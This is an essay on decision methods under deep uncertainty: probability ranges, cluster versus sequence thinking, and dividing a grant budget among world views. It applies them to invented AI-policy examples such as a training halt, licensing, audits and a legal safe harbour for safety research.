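Some philosophers and forecasters accept that discounting unchecked intuitions leaves no single estimate, and they use a range instead, an approach they call imprecise probability. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written about it at length, argues that when the evidence doesn't favour one number over nearby ones, picking one is arbitrary. Someone who holds a range of 0.25% to 12% declines to choose among the figures in it. She doesn't treat them as equally likely, because that would give her a single average of about 6%.

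A common decision rule for ranges is to reject an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure then saves 0.25 units on average if the risk is 0.25%, and 12 units if the risk is 12%. Whether to adopt it depends on its price:

| Cost of the measure | Net benefit at 0.25% | Net benefit at 12% | Verdict |
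|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 11.9 | Adopt |
| 3 | −2.75 | 9 | Either choice allowed |
| 20 | −19.75 | −8 | Reject |

The range is enough to decide on the cheap and the very expensive measures, but not on the one in between. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a stricter test, that a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. That would rule out even the cheapest measure here unless it had some other benefit. The commenter who objected to their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

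The verdicts also assume that the measure reduces the risk. If it might instead raise the risk by a twentieth, for instance by driving research into secrecy, it could do 6 units of harm when the risk is 12%. The rule then no longer recommends the measure, even if it is free. DiGiovanni thinks we often can't say whether an action does more good than harm in the distant future.

Ranges have problems too. The endpoints are themselves judgements, although an error in them matters only when it changes a verdict. New evidence may also move a range without narrowing it. An event ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't would move a range of 0.25% to 12% up to 2.4% to 58%, but the odds at the top would still be 54 times the odds at the bottom. If someone is so cautious that her range runs from 0% to 100%, no evidence can move either end.

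The philosopher Adam Elga raised a different objection in 2010. Suppose your probability for some event ranges from 10% to 90%, and someone offers you two bets. In the first, you lose $10 if the event happens and win $15 if it doesn't. In the second, you win $15 if it happens and lose $10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee a profit of $5. But each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in your range, so the rule lets you turn down both. Anyone with a single probability would take at least one, since the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. Defenders of ranges answer that you should consider the two bets as a package, which works when you know both are coming.

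A single choice doesn't reveal what probability a government assigns to a risk, although people who prefer single numbers also argue that everyone has to act on a single number anyway. If the government cares only about average costs and benefits, paying 3 units for the safety measure means acting as if the risk is at least 3%, and refusing means acting as if it is 3% or less. But it could also pay to avoid the worst case, or refuse because it can adopt the measure later.

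The argument is stronger when a government makes many such choices. If it decides each one separately, the rule allows it to pay 5 units for one measure and refuse another that gives the same protection for 1, which wastes money whatever the risk is. It can avoid this by using one working figure, such as 2%, for the whole budget. It can redo the calculation at 0.25% and at 12% to find out which spending depends on the figure chosen.

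## Weighing several perspectives side by side

A government that applies one working figure to its whole budget relies on a single model of the risk, even if it repeats the calculation with other figures. In 2014 Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog that people should usually make final choices by looking at a decision from several perspectives, seeing which choice each one favours, and limiting the influence of the perspectives they trust least. He called this cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, by contrast, a person combines her best guess on every factor in one chain or model and accepts the result.

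### Vaccines and space colonies

Karnofsky compares Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, with Charity B, which does research meant to improve the odds that humans will eventually colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives A saves per dollar, halves the figure because the evidence may be overstated, and halves it again for doubts about how well the charity is run. For B, she multiplies a tiny improvement in the odds of colonisation by the enormous number of lives she thinks it is worth. In Karnofsky's example, B still comes out ahead after she cuts this result by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and by 95% because charities like A have a better record.

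These cuts leave A with a quarter of its original estimate and B with 1/8,000 of its own. But B still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, and an estimate that counts the future inhabitants of other planets can easily be that large.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts. A's estimate is good and unlikely to be badly wrong, which is a major point in A's favour. B's estimate is higher, but she gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. She counts A's better management, expert support and track record as separate points, and chooses A without deciding how likely space colonisation is or how much it would be worth.

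How much weight to give a perspective depends on how robust it is. Karnofsky calls a view robust if it would probably stay the same after its holder gained more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. A vague impression can be more robust than an exact number. He would give no more weight to an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty than to an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. He limits how far an uncertain argument can affect the decision, whatever it concludes, but he doesn't treat uncertain probabilities as low.

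He usually adds a pull toward conventional conclusions, which he calls "regression to normality". The stranger the action an argument recommends, the more robust the argument has to be. One way to add this pull is to count "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives.

### Reasons for limiting uncertain arguments

When an estimate multiplies a chain of probabilities, one badly wrong number can make the result badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worthwhile and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If all ten are 65%, the product is 1.3%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the product falls to about 1 in 5 million. Karnofsky thinks missing conditions and inflated probabilities usually make unusual actions look better than they are. But a chain can also leave out other routes to the outcome, so correcting its errors doesn't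 always favour the conventional choice.

Karnofsky also argues that successful forecasting systems combine several models. If one model differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the system's designers would suspect a coding error. Combining forecasts helped in the 2022 tournament, but those forecasters all estimated the same quantities, which were later measured. Karnofsky offers no comparable test of whether cluster thinkers choose better between causes.

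Karnofsky's most vivid example is a drunk man who has reasoned that jumping from a height would have enormous benefits. A firm limit on what any such argument can justify would protect him, but adjusting the calculation for drunkenness wouldn't, because he would be guessing the adjustment while drunk. Karnofsky thinks almost everyone needs some of this caution when considering a strange action with large consequences. The worse the immediate harm, the more robust he wants the case for a distant benefit to be.

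Finally, he expects most of a donation's effects to come from factors nobody has listed. A chain can only include listed outcomes, but expert opinion may show "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point". This reason for deferring to experts is weaker for AI, since experts on AI disagree so much.

Despite all this, Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. Other people can inspect a chain of reasoning and argue with it. Following one can also lead to a new idea that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. In his experience, cluster thinkers often hold reasonable views on subjects they barely know but improve little with study, while sequence thinkers start with naive questions and end up understanding more. He recommends using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

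### Combining a wide estimate with a narrow one

Karnofsky (2014) sets out a formal version in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. Suppose one bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $100 if a business you know little about goes public, which you guess has a 50% chance. Both bets have an expected value of $50. More information wouldn't change your estimate for the coin, but it could change your estimate for the business a lot. Karnofsky therefore gives each perspective both an estimate and a spread, which is how far the estimate might move if the reasoning behind it improved. In the simplest version, he weights each estimate by one over the square of its spread, as in the shrinkage formula.

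As an invented example, suppose the record of similar projects suggests that a project will produce 1 unit of benefit per dollar, give or take a factor of 10. A speculative argument puts the benefit at a million units, give or take a factor of a million. In powers of ten, the estimates are 0 and 6 and the spreads are 1 and 6. The combined estimate is

(0 × 1 + 6 × 1/36) / (1 + 1/36) = 0.16,

or about 1.5 units. Changing the speculative argument gives these results:

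| Speculative estimate | Could be wrong by a factor of | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1,000 |

Making the claim a million times larger hardly affects the result, while making it more robust raises the result to 1,000. Someone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker should therefore strengthen the evidence instead of pointing to higher stakes.

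The combined figures in the table are medians, which can lead to different decisions than averages would. Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) describes Alice, who might invest $1,000 in a friend's phone software. Based on her guess at the odds of a huge success, the investment is worth $20,000. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and two friends' opinions suggest $500. Combining the three gives a median of $960. If the first estimate were $10⁵⁰ and far more uncertain, the median would be $896. If Alice were 80% sure that a better version of her first model would still give at least $10,000, the median would be $6,569.

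After a reader objected that expected value is an average, not a median, Karnofsky published the averages, which were about $5,300 for both the original case and the wildly optimistic one, and $11,700 for the robust one. The extreme claim still made almost no difference. But the investment looks like a loss for Alice if she goes by the median of $960, and excellent if she goes by the average of $5,300. Karnofsky says the averages are unrealistically high because he chose distributions that give a lot of probability to extreme values. So his example supports the cap, but Alice can't use it to decide whether to invest.

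### When the largest claims still dominate

Whether probability theory implies a cap depends on how rare extreme values are. Karnofsky's test is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013), a reply, examines this condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity working on AI risk, funded the reply and had an interest in the answer.

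Kaas uses a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the chance that one saves at least X is (10/X)ᵃ. A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. Kaas works through an exponent of 1.5, and the other two rows show what happens with fatter tails:

| Exponent | Chance of at least 1,000 lives | Chance of at least 100,000 | Chance × 1,000 | Chance × 100,000 |
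|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

With an exponent of 1.5, the larger claim initially matters a tenth as much as the smaller one. Evidence that raised the larger claim's odds by a further factor of ten would make the two matter equally. Kaas thinks an investigation can often supply such evidence, because nearly all of the million charities are obviously not trying to do anything on that scale. With an exponent of 0.5, the larger claim dominates from the start.

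Karnofsky rejects tails that fat because they have absurd consequences. For example, a stranger could take your money by promising to save an astronomical number of lives, a problem known as Pascal's Mugging. Kaas replies that a probability should come from a model of the world, not from a wish to avoid awkward decisions. That is right, but Kaas has no established model of the tail either. The problem is smaller for someone who counts only people alive today, because the loss from AI is then at most about eight billion lives.

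The simple formula also gives odd answers when two confident estimates conflict. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who commented on Karnofsky's essay, imagined one model that puts an action's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. The formula gives 1,089, which is extremely unlikely under either model. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the reader who had objected to the medians, replied that one of the models must be badly wrong. If each is equally likely to be right, the average is 5,500. Statisticians studying a related problem replace bell curves with heavier-tailed distributions. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends this so that a mistaken prior overrides the data less.

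### Whether to halt AI training for two years

Suppose a government is considering a two-year halt on training more capable AI, at a cost of $1 trillion. (All the figures in the example are invented unless they come with a source.) A sequence thinker might reason as follows:

- There is a 50% chance that AI capable of taking over will arrive within ten years.
- If it does, there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone.
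- The halt would remove 10% of that risk.
- Eight billion lives at $1 million each are worth $8,000 trillion.

The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $8,000 trillion, or $20 trillion, which is 20 times the cost. Replacing the 5% with 1%, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 if powerful AI arrives, still gives $4 trillion.

A cluster thinker could score how strongly each perspective favours the halt, and cap each score according to its robustness:

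| Perspective | Bearing on the halt | Score | Cap | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Much stronger systems will arrive soon, and oversight needs time | +2 | 5 | +2 |
| Theory of how AI could escape control | The halt might save everyone | +1,000 | 3 | +3 |
| Past technology alarms | Societies have usually managed feared technologies | −6 | 4 | −4 |
| Expert opinion | Experts favour more safety work but don't agree on a halt | −2 | 4 | −2 |
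| Total | | | | −1 |

The trend is fairly robust over a year or two. METR measured an 80% time horizon of about three hours in May 2026, and if that doubles every 4.5 months, it will reach about 125 hours by May 2028. But the ability to complete longer software tasks doesn't show that AI will be dangerous, so the score is modest.

The record of past alarms about AI is weaker than it may seem. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky accepts that most people who have thought their cause was hugely important must have been wrong, but he disputes the idea that experts have continually predicted human-level AI within a few years. A review he cites found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards thought human-level AI was possible in the medium term.

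So the cluster thinker narrowly rejects the halt, while the sequence thinker strongly supports it. The sequence thinker's argument depends heavily on the assumption that a halt reduces the risk. If a halt let less careful developers catch up, it might raise the risk by 10% instead. Given that possibility, the expected benefit, which was twenty times the cost under the original assumption, exceeds the cost only if the government is more than 52.5% sure that the halt would help.

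The chain also leaves out what people would lose by waiting. Carl Shulman, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, observed that huge gaps between options often appear because someone has explored the greatest possible gains for only one of them. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would otherwise have prevented 5% of deaths during those two years, six million more people would die because of the halt, which adds $6 trillion to its cost. The government would then need to be 67.5% sure that the halt would reduce the risk.

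The cluster verdict is fragile too, since raising the cap on the theory from 3 to 5 changes the total from −1 to +1. The two methods are more likely to agree on a less demanding rule, such as requiring companies to pass an outside inspection before AI systems do research without human review. If the past-alarms score for this rule rose to −1 and the expert score to +2, the total would be +6, or +3 without the theory, so a cluster thinker could support inspections even if she gave the theory no weight.

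#### Capping the stakes

The theory earns 3 points in the table whether losing control would kill a million people or everyone. Robert Wiblin, who works on finding effective ways to do good, raised this problem in a comment on Karnofsky's essay. He imagined a space charity that loses to a rival despite having the top score for potential impact. If scientists then discovered that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, the charity would still lose, because its score could not go any higher. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures occur where the most is at stake.

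Beckstead gave a more everyday example, in which an action might prevent a nuclear meltdown but would also be weird, rude and against company policy. He argued that three confident but minor objections shouldn't outweigh one uncertain argument about a disaster. Karnofsky replied that he limits only how much an uncertain argument can count. A moderately certain argument can matter a great deal if the stakes are high, and only an extremely uncertain one must carry little weight.

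That reply deals with the meltdown if there is decent evidence for it. It doesn't justify ignoring the difference between a million deaths and eight billion when both arguments are equally uncertain. A sensible amendment would be to cap arguments when comparing perspectives that differ in robustness, and to decide between equally robust ones by their stakes.

#### Putting everything into one chain

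Someone could also object that a careful chain of reasoning can include track records, expert opinion and unknown factors. This is true in principle, and Karnofsky's formal account is itself a single calculation. He presents both styles of reasoning as approximations to an ideal that nobody can fully carry out, and says they agree when the calculation is robust enough.

In practice, the difference is in how people make adjustments. The sequence thinker in the charity example divided B's estimate by a fixed 8,000, so a large enough claim could always overcome the discount. She could reproduce a cap only by discounting larger claims more heavily, and to do that she would need to know how quickly extreme values become rare. Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed about how quickly that happens.

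#### Choosing the weights

The caps in the halt example are intuitions that nobody has checked against outcomes. A person can set them to get the answer she wants. Helen Toner, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, noted that cluster thinking can look very similar to rationalisation, in which someone replaces each refuted argument with another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes each for the other. Beckstead suggests re-examining the remaining arguments when one fails badly.

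Counting perspectives separately can also double-count the theoretical arguments, since many AI experts formed their opinions by reading them. Colin Rust, another commenter, gave a version of Karnofsky's formula that corrects for correlated errors, but someone still has to estimate the correlations. As with reference classes, it helps to fix the list of perspectives and the caps in advance, and then report which changes would reverse the conclusion.

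#### Missing what is new

A pull toward normality could lead people to dismiss AI just as it began to change the world, and Karnofsky's history supports this worry. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, describes how he first encountered MIRI's arguments in 2007. Hardly any recognised experts endorsed them, and many people found them "wacky". He inferred that experts probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state.

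After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more AI researchers and got the impression that many had no interest in the dangers of AI but no concrete reason to dismiss them. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, but it received a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from the lack of endorsements. In 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy.

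Cluster thinking probably delayed his large bet on AI by several years, but it didn't prevent it. His mistake was to count experts' silence as their opinion. A cluster thinker can avoid this by checking whether the experts have studied the question, and giving their view almost no weight if they haven't. His mistake doesn't show that the arguments he dismissed were correct, and he still thinks it unwise to bet on an idea merely because nobody has found a flaw in it.

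What counts as normal also depends on how far back one looks. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes an AI-driven explosion in growth look bizarre. Over all of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and *Forecasting transformative AI* cites a projection of that longer trend in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065. A cluster thinker who includes only the two-century trend has assumed from the start that rapid change is abnormal. She should include both trends, with a low cap on the weight of the longer one because data on ancient economies are poor.

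## Dividing resources among world views that cannot be ranked

A cluster thinker weighs several perspectives but still makes a single decision. A donor with a large budget can instead divide the money among them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), adopted this approach in 2016 and called it worldview diversification.

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a world view as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, values or methods, and it is often hard to tell which of these people disagree about. The main example compares malaria prevention with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated that its top charity saved a year of human life per $100 or so. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens per dollar, which Karnofsky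 converts to one year of hen life per cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of hen life counts as much as a year of human life, and none if hens don't matter morally. The two options are about equally good only if the value of a hen's year falls within a narrow range between these extremes, so a donor who knew the right value would almost certainly fund just one of them.

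### How the shares are set

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy described three main world views. People who hold the first judge a grant by its effect on the long-run future of civilisation. The other two concern the next few decades, and differ over whether animals count. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", one or more for each view. It would start by sizing each bucket according to its credence in the view, which it suggested estimating as the probability that one would endorse the view after long reflection. It could then enlarge a bucket if the view implied that more was at stake or offered unusually good opportunities. Staff would write down their own figures and discuss the differences, and the funders would make the final decision.

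Open Philanthropy expected to put more than half the money into long-term causes, including AI risk, and about 10% into "straightforward charity" such as GiveWell's recommendations. It meant the 10% to be large enough to show a serious commitment to helping people in need, and didn't derive the figure from anyone's credence.

Each bucket then has its own standard for grants, as described in *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money. A manager of the long-term bucket might ask how much a grant lowers the chance that civilisation collapses, while a manager of a near-term bucket might ask how many people it helps. Neither manager has to show that a grant is better than the other's.

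Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* confirms that the organisation still divides large budgets this way. It now names four world views, centred on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It allocates money mainly by how credible it finds each one, but gives no percentages and says it has no precise formula. A commenter on *Eric Dalva's quick takes* notes that the organisation now features only selected grants, which makes the actual split hard to see.

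A recent decision shows how much a budget can change for other reasons. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That is close to the total it directed to all causes in 2025, which was just over $1 billion according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The main reason was that it expected to have much more money for global health in future. It also wanted to bring its standard for health grants into line with GiveWell's, because if one funder's last dollar does more good than the other's, moving money between them helps more people. This is ordinary optimisation within one world view, where grants can be measured in the same unit. Berger also thought the grants added modest diversification, but a colleague thought the comparison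 of standards already covered that.

### The arguments for splitting

Karnofsky begins with the case against dividing resources among world views. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but donors don't go bankrupt if they fail to do any good, so they can back whatever has the highest expected value. If one world view seemed to offer 10,000 times as much good as the others, even a 1% chance that it was right would justify giving it everything.

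His first reply is that returns diminish. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten world views, and a tenth of the money does five units of good under the best and one under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly produces 5 + 9 = 14 units, while giving it all to the best produces 2 × 5 = 10. Concentrating the money would beat an even spread only if the best view were more than nine times as good as each of the others. This argument works for disagreements about facts as well as values, as long as the donor can compare the amounts of good. It fails for causes that can absorb huge sums, such as cash transfers to poor people. It also fails for small donors, and Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year.

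Moral disagreement can make world views impossible to compare. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for a hundredth of a human or for a billionth. If she measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth about 0.5% of a human on average, so 200 chickens equal one person. If she measures in chicken lives, a person is worth about 500 million chickens on average, because the two possibilities are 100 and a billion. The answers differ only because she changed the unit. The 2018 update used a similar example to argue that some world views have no common scale. In debates about AI, the problem arises between people who count future generations and people who count only those alive now. It doesn't arise between two people who agree about how bad a death is and disagree only about how many deaths AI will cause.

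Karnofsky's next argument doesn't require a common scale. Suppose ten people with different values don't yet know which of them will become rich. Under his assumption about returns, a rich person who keeps all the money achieves two units of good by her own standard, and one who shares it equally achieves one unit by each person's standard. In advance, keeping the money offers each person a one in ten chance of two units, or 0.2 on average, while sharing guarantees one. They would all agree to share, even though the one who becomes rich would then lose half of what she could have achieved.

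This "veil of ignorance" argument is strongest when the ten would still disagree after learning all the facts. People who share the same values and disagree only about AI could do better by agreeing to move money as evidence comes in.

Spreading money also keeps options open, because a funder whose views change can expand quickly in a field where it already has staff and knowledge. For disagreements about AI, this favours spending early on the most urgent view rather than spending equally on each. Money saved for later will be useless if AI causes a catastrophe within three years, but a fund that spends too much on preventing one can still change course if nothing happens.

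Finally, a funder that works in several fields can apply lessons from one to another and judge its record better. If it backs ten unrelated long shots, each with a 10% chance of success, it has a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% if it backs only one. If all ten failed, that would suggest something was wrong with its judgement. Karnofsky admits that the same reasoning lies behind all the bets, which weakens the test. A success with hens would also be little evidence about whether the funder is right about AI.

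### A fund with three views of AI

Suppose a fund has $100 million and its managers find three views of AI plausible. People who expect a catastrophe soon would spend the money on keeping AI systems under control. People who expect slow and manageable change, like Kapoor and colleagues, would spend it on a broad range of defences, especially on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. People who think the harms AI already causes matter most might pay for investigations of unfair automated decisions. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues come close to this third view in *How AI Fails Us*, where they argue that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

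In this invented example, the managers' credence is 20% in the catastrophe view and 50% and 30% in the other two. The first million dollars spent on a view does 10 units of good if the view is catastrophe and 2 units if it is either of the others, provided the view is right. If the view is wrong, the money does no good. Multiplying by credence gives an expected 2 units for catastrophe, and 1 unit and 0.6 units for the other two.

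With constant returns, the fund should put everything into preventing a catastrophe. With Karnofsky's diminishing returns, spending ten times as much does twice as much good, so spending x million does x^0.301 times as much good as spending the first million. In the best split, the last dollar in each budget then does the same expected good. This makes each budget's share proportional to the expected good of its first million raised to the power 1/(1 − 0.301), or 1.43.

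| How the fund splits $100 million | Catastrophe soon | Slow change | Present harms | Expected good, constant returns | Expected good, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to credence | 20 | 50 | 30 | 108 | 9.8 |
| All to the highest expected value | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 8.0 |
| Best split if returns diminish | 64.5 | 24 | 11.5 | 160 | 10.9 |

If returns are constant, dividing resources among world views in proportion to credence loses almost half the expected good. If returns diminish, this division loses only 9%, while putting everything into one view loses 26%.

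This result depends on the stakes being fairly similar. If the first million spent on preventing a catastrophe were worth 1,000 units instead of 10, the best split would give catastrophe prevention more than 99.9% of the money, even with diminishing returns, and splitting by credence would lose 38% of the expected good. Someone who counts all future generations could easily claim stakes that high. To justify a substantial share for the other views, the managers would need to cap the claimed stakes, as a cluster thinker does, or deny that the views can be measured in the same unit.

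### Trades that fixed shares prevent

A fund that fixes each view's share every year can miss trades that would benefit both sides by their own standards. Suppose the managers of the slow-change budget lend $10 million to the catastrophe budget now, in return for $15 million in 2035. The catastrophe managers expect that by then AI will either have done its damage or be under control, so they lose little by repaying. The slow-change managers expect to still have plenty of good uses for the money.

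Open Philanthropy recognised this problem in 2018. It imagined a deal in which the long-term bucket would get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be high, and the near-term bucket would get more if the risk was low. It also thought a fund should give up a modest amount of good under one view for an exceptional amount under another. But it was unsure how to identify such deals, and its current explanation doesn't mention them. The deals should be fairly easy to enforce within a single organisation. It is harder to find staff who can argue sincerely for each side when setting the terms.

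### Counting the views

With equal shares, each of the three AI views gets about $33 million. If someone splits "catastrophe soon" into "AI takes over" and "people misuse AI", there are four views, and the two catastrophe views together get $50 million, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Splitting by credence avoids this if the two new credences add up to the old one, but their total may still exceed it, as support theory predicts. A sensible rule is to merge views that lead to much the same grants. Open Philanthropy did this in 2018 when it treated long-term views as nearly the same whether or not they count animals. The list of views can still change. In 2018 Open Philanthropy funded science as a separate allocation for practical reasons, and it now counts scientific progress as one of its four world views.

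### Unchecked credences

When returns diminish steeply, even a large mistake in the credences does little harm, much as rough weights work well in Dawes's formulas. This matters because the credences of 20%, 50% and 30% are themselves unvalidated intuitions, and a critic can say that diversification just moves the guesswork into the budget. Suppose the right credence in a catastrophe soon is 10% or 40% instead of 20%, with the other two adjusted in proportion. The best share of the budget for that world view is then 36% or 88% instead of 64.5%, but a fund that kept the original split would lose only about 3% of the expected good in either case. The loss is much larger if returns barely diminish or the managers have badly misjudged the stakes.

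Open Philanthropy's own answer was to examine its assumptions more openly. Its *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* promised "worldview investigations" to document debatable views and invite outside criticism. These investigations can expose weak reasoning, but they can't provide outcomes against which to check views about the long-run future.

Dividing money within one organisation is also different from having several independent funders. The forum post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* relays a worry that a single funder with one mindset can spread a philosophical or methodological error through a whole field. Donors who share this worry can use other allocators, such as the fund described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which models its own split across causes. However, Rethink Priorities discloses that it has received grants from Coefficient Giving.

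### When grants work against each other

Research grants based on different world views can usually coexist, but political campaigns may cancel each other out. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon might fund a campaign to require government licences for powerful AI models, including those whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such licensing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, arguing that rivals would catch up within months and that enforcement would give governments growing control over what people may build and publish. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the institute, argues that drastic interventions could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

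If the fund gives $10 million to each side of the licensing campaign, it may achieve nothing. It would do better to spend the $20 million on something both sides want. But a government deciding on a law can't divide the law between the two sides, because models either need a licence or they don't.

#### Bargaining over one decision

One approach is to imagine that representatives of each view bargain. The 2018 update mentions a rule called minimax relative concession. Each side's concession is how far an option falls short of its favourite, as a share of the gap between its favourite and what it would get without a deal. The rule selects the option whose largest concession is smallest. In this invented example, each group scores its favourite at 100 and no deal at 0:

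| Option | Catastrophe soon | Slow change | Present harms | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the training of stronger AI | 100 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Require outside audits of AI | 50 | 80 | 70 | 50% |
| Spend only on resilience | 10 | 100 | 40 | 90% |
| Ban automated decisions about jobs and benefits | 20 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

The rule selects audits. If each view's favourite instead received votes in proportion to the managers' credence in that view, spending only on resilience would win with 50% of the vote, although the catastrophe group considers it almost useless. Listing a view twice doesn't change the bargaining rule's result, so the rule avoids the counting problem. But because the rule ignores credence, it protects a view that the managers think has a 1% chance of being right as much as one they put at 50%. Scoring every favourite at 100 also hides how much each group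 thinks is at stake.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different model in 2009, an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain over many decisions, so a small group can trade votes on matters it cares little about for support on those it cares about most. Delegates who expect a catastrophe might support a ban on automated hiring decisions in return for stricter audits. They can't claim extra seats by pointing to higher stakes, which keeps them from taking over, but the parliament may then give too little weight to a real emergency. The same few people also have to imagine every delegate, and they will probably argue best for the view they already hold.

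### A legal safe harbour as a test

Another approach is to look for policies that every view supports. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Kapoor and Narayanan favour measures that improve resilience, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI. They also say that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who see it as an abnormal one both tend to support transparency requirements, audits and safe harbours for safety research.

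A safe harbour would protect researchers who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits or account bans for breaking a company's terms of use. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon has reason to support it, because more outsiders could look for dangerous abilities. If she worries that published findings would help attackers, a rule requiring researchers to warn the company first would reduce that risk. Someone who expects slow change can support it because it helps people find and fix faults without restricting what companies release.

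Whether people focused on present harms would accept legal protection for safety research depends on how "safety research" is defined. If it includes work on discrimination, invasions of privacy and the deception of consumers, the law would protect research they already want done. They would gain almost nothing from a definition limited to weapons and loss of control, and may see it as another sign that policymakers care more about speculative dangers. All three groups could accept the broader definition, and it would help whether the risk of catastrophe is high or negligible, since researchers would find ordinary faults either way.

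Despite this agreement, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action on any of the three measures. They attribute this partly to how hard it has become for the US government to make policy through its normal process.

A policy that everyone accepts may also be far too weak. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, says the urgency of governing AI "cannot be overstated". If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a safe harbour removes a hundredth of that risk, 9.9% remains. Someone who believes those figures will support the safe harbour and still demand licences or a halt, which the other two groups may reject.
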